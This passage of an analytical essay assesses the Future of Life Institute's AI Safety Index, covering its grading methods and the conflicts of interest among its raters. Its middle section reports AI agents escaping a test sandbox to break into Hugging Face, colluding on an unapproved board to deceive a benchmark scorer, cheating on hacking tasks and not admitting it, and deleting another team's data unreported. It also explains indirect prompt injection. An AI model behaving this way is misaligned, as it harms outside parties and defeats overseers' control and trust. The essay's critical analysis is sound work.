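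The institute's use of SaferAI's assessment did not create the agreement between the two totals. Removing Safety Frameworks from the July 2025 Index would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in the same order, so the correlation with SaferAI would still be 0.7. Both raters may instead have noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than the others about how they manage risk.

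Raters can also disagree when they use the same indicators. In July 2025, the institute used SaferAI's assessment, and Google DeepMind got a D+ for its safety framework. In December 2025, the institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators but gave its own grades, and Google DeepMind got a C+, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. The higher grade accounted for between 0.10 and 0.23 points of the 0.32-point rise in the company's overall score in that edition.

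Google DeepMind revised its framework between the two editions. In response, Stelling and colleagues lowered several of its scores and put it 14 percentage points behind Anthropic. SaferAI and the panel disagreed about the same document, perhaps because the panel valued its wider coverage of manipulation and misalignment more than SaferAI did, or cared less about vague wording. The three-step rise in Google DeepMind's grade was therefore probably due more to the change of graders than to the company.

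## Whether high scores go with safer conduct

The Future of Life Institute has to take companies' official reports on trust. A high grade in its AI Safety Index is evidence of safety only if the company does what its documents describe and doing so makes its models less dangerous. A company might exaggerate its tests, or test a model well, find it dangerous and release it anyway.

### What a detailed card is evidence of

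Careful companies are probably more likely than careless ones to publish detailed system cards. How much a reader can infer from a card depends on how large that difference is. Suppose half of all developers test their models well, and that 80% of these developers publish an impressive card, compared with 30% of the others. A reader who sees such a card should put the chance that its developer tests well at

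0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

Without a card, the chance that a developer tests well falls to 22%. In this invented example, disclosure is real evidence of good testing but still misleads fairly often, since more than a quarter of the developers with impressive cards test badly. If a law made every developer publish such a card, readers could infer nothing from its existence. The chance would return to 50%, and readers would have to judge developers by what the cards contained.

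The panel could compare documents with conduct in one area, whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers found the records of several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, inconsistent with their policies. The sharpest contrast was at Meta, which scored reasonably well for its policy but was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company. Journalists and former employees can expose this kind of conduct, but they are much less likely to find out that a company ran a biology test carelessly.

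The institute also calls companies' stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It says that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassured the public about safety while their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation conflicted with those assurances. This is a problem for the index because much of its evidence comes from company statements. Reviewers can lower a grade for such a gap only if they know about it.

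Companies don't make all of their important work public. They rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute cannot assess it and looks instead at how they evaluate their models' cybersecurity risks. But a company that is good at measuring whether its model could hack other people may still be bad at protecting the model from theft.

### How candour and silence affect the grades

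Reviewers can only mark down faults they know about, so a company that reports a fault may get a lower grade than one that hides the same fault. For example, OpenAI admitted that outside testing had ended only after broad internal use, and the institute then recommended that the company evaluate the risks of internal use before that use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had left the question blank, and neither received that recommendation.

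A grade can also be too low, because a company that tests its models well but publishes nothing gets the same "Not Mentioned" as one that runs no tests.

Not responding seems to lower a company's score more than answering candidly does. The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places in July 2026. There are 126 ways to choose five companies out of nine, so this would happen less than 1% of the time if answering had nothing to do with rank. The answers may have raised the grades, or careful companies may be more willing to answer. The pattern is also fragile, because Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not respond.

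A company that wanted a high grade would do best to answer the survey but skip the embarrassing questions. If reviewers assumed the worst about every blank, a company would gain by answering unless the truth was that bad. However, this rule would be unfair to companies with good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping the details of a biology test away from attackers.

Disclosing problems does not always lower a developer's grade. Reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. The company got a C- for Current Harms, higher than Meta's D-.

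### The break-ins of 2026

The institute published its grades on 7 July 2026 and ranked OpenAI first in Risk Assessment. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents had escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real security flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

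Models from Anthropic and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

These incidents involve the top three companies in the Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but there are too few cases to establish that high grades go with worse conduct. The top companies might also have more known incidents even if they were more careful than the rest.

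One reason high-scoring companies may have more accidents in testing is that they run more of the tests in which such accidents happen. According to *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Graders give credit for this form of elicitation. A company that never tests its models' hacking skills cannot have an accident in a hacking test, and weak models are less able to break out. A fair comparison would therefore need to account for the models' abilities and the number of test runs at each company, but none of the Index's indicators covers the number of runs.

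The public also learns about only some incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July. If the agents had broken into a company that did not notice or kept quiet, outsiders might have heard about it much later or never. Nobody knows how many similar cases companies with lower grades have had.

The incident is also a better test of OpenAI's Existential Safety grade than of its Risk Assessment grade. Risk Assessment covers how well a company looks for danger, while Existential Safety includes its controls on the models it uses internally. OpenAI's D+ in Existential Safety gave readers less reason to expect it to contain its agents. But that was also the highest grade in the domain, so readers could not have used it to identify OpenAI as the company most likely to have an accident.

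The incidents show that a developer can lead in Risk Assessment without having its models under control. They are still consistent with the claim that OpenAI tests its models more broadly than its competitors do.

### Cheating by models that the panel graded

A study by the UK AI Security Institute gives a closer comparison because it includes two of the models in the panel's Risk Assessment sheet, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The institute gave models capture-the-flag hacking challenges. It counted an action as cheating if it was outside the task's scope or explicitly banned and the model used it as a shortcut to the goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that most of the models would not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong.

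GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI, which led in Risk Assessment, therefore had the slightly higher rate. Each model had 475 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, which includes zero, so chance could explain the whole difference. Anthropic and OpenAI also had almost the same Risk Assessment grade, so there was no reason to expect a large gap in cheating.

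The study covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it cannot show whether models from companies with Ds and Fs cheat more. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in, cheated in 12.6% of runs, a rate close to those of the models the panel graded.

### Gray Swan's tests and CheatBench

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares more developers and keeps its test items private so companies cannot train on them. Its reward hacking benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one task described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not file a report. Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, so small acts of cheating may be a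 warning sign.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own benchmark, CheatBench, with tasks in ten areas, including mathematics, coding and office work. The next table shows the results of both benchmarks beside the Index scores for July 2026. A dash means neither the tracker's front page nor the press reports give a figure.

| Developer | Index score | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in CheatBench |
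|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 11% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% | Gemini: 75% |
| Meta | 1.32 | – | Muse Spark 1.3: 39% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Grok: 78% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | DeepSeek: 75% |

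Gray Swan's results fit the Index well if each of the five developers is represented by its best reported model. The order is then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and xAI. The Index has the same order except that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. A random order would match at least this well about 4% of the time.

However, the result depends heavily on the choice of model. If Gemini 3.8 Flash replaces Gemini 4 Neon as Google DeepMind's model, the company drops to last place and the correlation falls to 0.6. These two Google models differ by 54.8 percentage points, while the best models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ by only 7.2 points. A buyer who used the company's grade to predict how often a particular Gemini model cheats could be badly wrong.

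The margins of error are wide too. Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just outside it. Neon's score has its own margin of error, so the ranking of Anthropic and Google DeepMind is uncertain even for their best models.

Different models did best on other tests. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. According to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report, two more Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on this test, with Anthropic's models close behind. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% against Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, each would have about a 17% chance of succeeding against Nemotron and less than a 0.2% chance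 against Argon.

Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against biological misuse are closer to the main subject of a system card. A single attempt to get forbidden help succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These results place OpenAI above Google DeepMind, as the Index does. But attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, at least one in 20 would succeed about 44% of the time against Astra and 72% of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, but Gray Swan did find that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

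Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate in CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any OpenAI model in that comparison must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, far more than OpenAI's newer models did in Gray Swan's test. Google's and DeepSeek's models had the same rate, although the companies were 1.54 points apart in the Index.

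The benchmarks probably disagree because they test different models and give them different opportunities to misbehave. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can also sometimes keep cheating under control. *CheatBench* (2026) cautions that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities the researchers had planted, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found one that nobody had planted.

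Even a strong correlation between grades and behaviour would not show that disclosure makes models safer. A company with a large safety staff can both write better system cards and train safer models, so the staff could explain the correlation. The grades would still help a buyer who knew nothing else about a model.

Gray Swan also has ties to the companies it tests. Gray Swan (2026) advertises that leading developers use its benchmarks before they release their models. Those developers may have fixed the kinds of weaknesses it looks for, so their models could look safer than they would against unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Forbes BiH, *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*). These ties are a reason to want another group to repeat the test, though they don't show that OpenAI's low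 cheating rate is wrong.

### How quickly the grades age

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to the panel the same day. It published the grades on 7 July, so they did not reflect almost five weeks of events. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later, and by the end of July both OpenAI and Anthropic had released flagship models newer than those in the Risk Assessment sheet.

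The grades in the Future of Life Institute's July report are less current than its introduction. The panel graded Anthropic and OpenAI on the testing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the introduction, the institute describes Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June and the US Commerce Department's order within days to suspend it on national security grounds. The institute also mentions restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model.

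A new version can behave very differently from the last one. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. OpenAI claims a similar improvement between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI produced that figure, and like the rest of a system card it needs outside confirmation. A new model could also be worse than its predecessor, so readers cannot assume that an old grade is too low.

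The Index comes out twice a year, and companies release new flagship models every few months, so it will usually describe models that have already been replaced. The institute could reduce the problem by naming the tested model beside each Risk Assessment grade, or by adding a note when a company publishes a new card. Regrading every new model would take much more of the reviewers' time. Gray Swan can keep up more easily because it runs the same benchmarks on each release, but those benchmarks do not cover topics such as whistleblowing or who can stop a release.

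eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) tells companies that buy AI systems to treat the Index as a guide to how a supplier is run and to ask the supplier for current test results. This advice fits the way different grades age. A whistleblowing policy or a company's legal structure can stay the same through several generations of models, so a Governance and Accountability grade from July may still be roughly right in December. By then, Anthropic's Risk Assessment grade describes the testing of a model that is three Opus versions old.

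## The neutrality of the raters

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for laws that would restrict the companies it grades. In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. In early 2026 the institute began an $8 million advertising campaign aimed at voters in five US states. In December 2026 it proposed a bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, that would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or releases certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call this kind of work AI doomerism and say it would help China win the AI race.

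The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls the AI Safety Index "impartial" in its summary of the July 2026 grades, but also writes that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. These aims can conflict, because low grades support the institute's case for regulation. It often makes that case when it presents the grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the December edition, quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying that US AI companies are less regulated than restaurants. Three days later, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Tegmark wanted an AI version of the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines.

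The institute responds that outsiders give the grades and anyone can read the evidence they received. It also says its staff searched for evidence on every company in the same way. These are real safeguards, but staff still choose the companies and indicators, condense the evidence and write the key findings. In the July findings, they presented some harsh comments by one reviewer as the panel's view. This may have been careless editing, but it is also the kind of slant one would expect from a campaign group.

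### Indicators that involve the institute itself

One of the ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute lists the statement among its own open letters. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* confirms that the institute put the letter forward, and Kulp reports that the institute recruited public figures to sign.

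The institute therefore gives its reviewers a reason to reward companies for joining its own campaign. In the grading sheet, it defines the statement as an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition, without mentioning that it organised the letter. It argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially if its leaders sign.

Endorsing the ban is relevant to safety if one agrees with it, but a company's leaders might take the danger seriously and still think a ban is bad policy, or they might not sign letters at all. When Anthropic did not join the 2023 letter, its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. The grading sheet lists six signatories at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind, none of them in corporate leadership.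 Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed.

The same domain includes an indicator for answering the institute's survey. Reviewers also see the survey answers under other indicators, so a company can get credit twice for the same disclosure.

Neither indicator can have had much effect on the ranking unless reviewers gave it unusual weight. If all ten indicators in the domain counted equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score. Getting an A instead of an F would then add about 0.07 points on one indicator and 0.13 on both, less than any gap between the top five companies. But Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud to fifth place by 0.01 points, and it did better on both indicators.

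Other indicators in this domain cover whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and how the company has responded to proposed safety laws. These also favour companies that agree with the institute. The institute reports, for example, that Mistral has been the most dismissive of such risks, and Mistral got a D- in the domain.

### The reviewers' views

Axios cautioned that several reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI, and named Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. The table lists the seven people who graded the July 2026 edition.

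| Reviewer | Position | Public role or views |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | Endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which Tegmark helped coordinate |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal | Initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor, HEC Montréal | Criticised chatbot companies in the institute's December 2025 press release |
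| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode | Leads a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Advises governments and industry leaders |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Renmin University of China | Leads a Beijing institute for AI safety and serves on a UN advisory body |
| Sharon Li | Associate professor, University of Wisconsin-Madison | Researches how to make AI reliable |

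The Future of Life Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". It does not explain what counts as a conflict. The term usually refers to financial or employment ties, and a reviewer with no such ties to the companies can still have firm opinions about them.

Those opinions could easily affect how strict a reviewer is. In the December press release, Russell asks companies to prove they can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. A reviewer who held companies to that standard in the Existential Safety domain would have to fail all of them.

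On the other hand, the reviewers share their worry about catastrophe with people they grade. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all signed a 2023 statement warning that AI could cause human extinction (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). People who study these dangers are also more likely than others to worry about them, so a panel without worried people would lack much of the relevant expertise. The institute could still have included a specialist who thinks the danger is exaggerated, but neither its biographies nor the press coverage describes any of the seven reviewers that way.

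### The ranking without Existential Safety

The reviewers' beliefs are likely to matter most in the Existential Safety domain, which covers whether companies are prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this subject. Someone who doubts that such AI is coming soon would see little point in grading companies on their preparedness for it.

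One way to test the effect of this domain is to remove it and average the remaining five. In July 2026 Anthropic got C+, B-, B-, B and B+ in those domains, which gives

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 5 = 2.80.

This is a B-, compared with the C+ that Anthropic actually received.

The letter grades leave out decimals, so the result is approximate. A better estimate starts from the published overall score. Anthropic's 2.66 means its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. Its D+ in Existential Safety stands for a score from 1.3 to 1.7, so the other five add up to between 14.26 and 14.66 and average between 2.85 and 2.93. The table gives both calculations for each company.

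| Company | Published score | Average of the other five letters | Range based on the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.80 | 2.85 to 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.26 | 2.40 to 2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.14 | 2.15 to 2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.44 to 1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.92 to 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.90 to 1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
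| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

The top four and bottom three companies stay in the same order under either method, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are too close to rank. The domain therefore affects the companies' grades more than their ranking. Without it, the institute could not have reported that no company scored above a C+, and OpenAI would probably have kept the C+ it lost in July.

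The December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), gives a similar result. Without Existential Safety, its grades again give Anthropic an average of 2.80, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay second and third. The other five companies all got an F in Existential Safety and finished within 0.19 points of each other overall. Since an F can stand for any score below 0.7, outsiders can't work out how those five would rank without that domain.

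Removing one domain cannot reveal a bias that runs through all of them. A reviewer who distrusts AI companies may grade them strictly on whistleblowing and risk assessment too. In every domain, staff may have chosen indicators that favour companies with large safety departments and many published policies. If so, the ranking would stay the same whichever domain one removed. Information Sharing contains the indicators on the statement and the survey. Dropping it as well leaves the top four in order, but the same objection applies.

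Giving the same grading sheets to a second panel with different views would be a more informative test. If both panels ranked the companies the same way but gave different grades, readers could trust the ranking and treat the grades themselves as a matter of opinion. The institute has not published such a comparison.

### A founder's stake in Anthropic

Favouritism toward one company could also affect every domain, and the institute has a financial link to Anthropic, which ranks first. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, was one of Anthropic's first investors. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that he led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and that the exact size of his stake is not public.

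Forbes estimated Tallinn's stake in Anthropic at 1.15%, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At Anthropic's public offering price in November 2026, the stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he had invested. If a good safety reputation raised Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, he would gain about $15.6 million on paper.

Tallinn told Semafor that he invests in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety. He said this plan had failed and that he was disappointed when Anthropic did not sign the 2023 letter. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014.

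Other evidence makes it unlikely that the institute protects Anthropic. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Tegmark and others signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". He urged potential investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). In the July edition, Anthropic was the only company reviewers explicitly criticised for military work, although the institute also described such work by xAI, Mistral and others. SaferAI and Stein-Perlman also ranked Anthropic first, though they relied on much of the same evidence.

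Tegmark's signature creates the opposite problem for the next edition, because the institute will have to present grades for a company that its chair has publicly condemned. The statement doesn't contradict the July ranking, since a company can be the best of nine and still be unsafe. But Anthropic may reasonably wonder whether the institute's staff will select evidence about it fairly.

The Center for AI Safety, which supplies some of the benchmarks in the Current Harms domain, published the statement, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. A co-founder of xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, signed it. SCAI's biography *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, so he has ties both to Anthropic and to the organisation that accused it. These ties could bias ratings for or against Anthropic, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a grade.

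According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, provided seed money for the institute's first grant programme shortly after its founding in 2014. xAI still received an F, so there is little sign that his support helped it. The institute's largest named gift came from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, and part of it serves as an endowment. The institute does not accept donations from Big Tech.

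That rule keeps developers from paying for their grades but doesn't cover a founder's personal investments. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies to describe any financial, governance or commercial ties to their outside testers. Its own methodology doesn't list the equivalent ties for its founders and reviewers, and the Index's stated limitations don't mention Tallinn's stake. The institute should disclose both, since it asks companies for the same kind of information.

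### How developers have replied

Most developers have not publicly disputed particular grades. After the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would continue to innovate on safety and governance as its models became more capable, according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). The American Bazaar quotes OpenAI as saying it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

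None of these statements identifies an error in the Index. Five companies answered the July 2026 survey, which suggests that they care about their grades, though companies may also answer only because refusing would lower their grades. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he gave no examples.

### Open-weight developers

Mistral objected to the method, telling Axios that the Index penalises open-weight models like its own. It argued that businesses using such a model can adjust it and add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine it. Mistral also considers it dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else.

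At least one indicator supports Mistral's complaint. In Current Harms, reviewers consider whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company can restrict such training when it sells access to a model on its own servers, but not when it lets people download the model. With equal weights, though, an A instead of an F on this indicator would add only about 0.07 points to Mistral's overall score and leave it in last place.

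Mistral's grades mostly have other causes, including that it has no safety framework and has published no tests for dangerous capabilities. It could have provided both and still released the model openly. OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss models show that a developer can examine what someone determined to misuse an open-weight model might do with it.

The indicator on removing safeguards also measures a real danger. Mistral's argument works for a business that wants to use a model responsibly, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack will not add safety controls. The Index does less to recognise the benefits of openness. Reviewers can give credit for supporting outside researchers, including by giving them access to models, but this is one indicator in the Existential Safety domain, where Mistral got an F. No indicator covers Mistral's worry about concentrated power.

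Outsiders can't tell from the ranking whether openness itself lowers a company's grade. Krishan notes that the top four companies are American and have closed models, while Mistral and the open-weight Chinese developers are near the bottom. But xAI, also American and closed, finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Tegmark told Krishan that the leaders might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety longest, but he declined to speculate. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

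### Chinese developers

With its annex on Chinese regulation, the institute tries to keep reviewers from underrating companies that follow government rules instead of publishing their own commitments. It divides the rules into five types:

- **National binding rules** require measures such as security assessments before release and labels on AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover.
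- **Local binding rules** mostly promote the industry, and companies that ignore them mainly risk losing subsidies and other benefits.
- **Voluntary technical standards** carry no penalties themselves, but regulators use them to decide whether a company has obeyed the binding rules.
- **Draft rules and standards** have no legal force but tell companies what is likely to come.
- **Policy guidance** signals the government's priorities and can affect who gets public money.

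The annex helps reviewers avoid some misunderstandings. For example, the standard GB/T 45654-2025 is officially voluntary, but AI providers use it for the security assessments that the law requires. An American reviewer might otherwise assume that a company could safely ignore it.

The institute does not tell reviewers how much credit to give for obeying the law. It says it is not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft rules, and leaves the question to the panel. It reports that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. This suggests that reviewers gave some credit for compliance, but the institute also criticises the same companies for "complete passivity" in deferring to the government.

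This criticism is fair where the law has gaps. A company could obey every Chinese law without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons. The F grades for Risk Assessment are therefore a reasonable judgement of what the public knows about these companies' tests.

Some of the Information Sharing indicators are less suited to Chinese companies. One is whether a company has submitted a report under a G7 process, and staff noted beside the blank entries for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek that these companies are not based in a G7 country. Another is whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Reviewers can disregard both indicators for Chinese companies, but the method doesn't require it. The effect on the ranking is probably small, since Meta also submitted no G7 report and declined to sign the EU code, and still finished fourth.

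### SaferAI and Stein-Perlman

SaferAI both helps write standards and applies them. The Future of Life Institute's panel uses SaferAI's indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain, and SaferAI ranked G42 third of twelve companies after helping to write G42's framework. An organisation that rates a company it has advised may be inclined to judge its own advice favourably. However, SaferAI published its reasons, so readers can check them, and G42 scored well below Anthropic and OpenAI.

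SaferAI's influence on what counts as a good framework is harder to check. SaferAI believes companies should express risk in numbers, and in July 2026 the institute recommended measurable or quantitative thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers may have reached this view independently. But if SaferAI is wrong to expect numbers that nobody yet knows how to calculate, two raters are now giving companies the same mistaken advice.

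Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch around his main concern, catastrophe. Scheming prevention has the second-largest weight, and none of the seven categories is devoted to everyday harms such as chatbots encouraging suicide. A reader who thinks scheming is far-fetched would want different weights, but the site's scores still show which companies tested their models or published safety research.

Stein-Perlman says the site had no funding, so he does not face the same questions about donors as the institute. But readers don't always know who a lone rater is. In the online discussion of his 2025 scorecard, one reader admitted confusing him with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, the top-ranked company.
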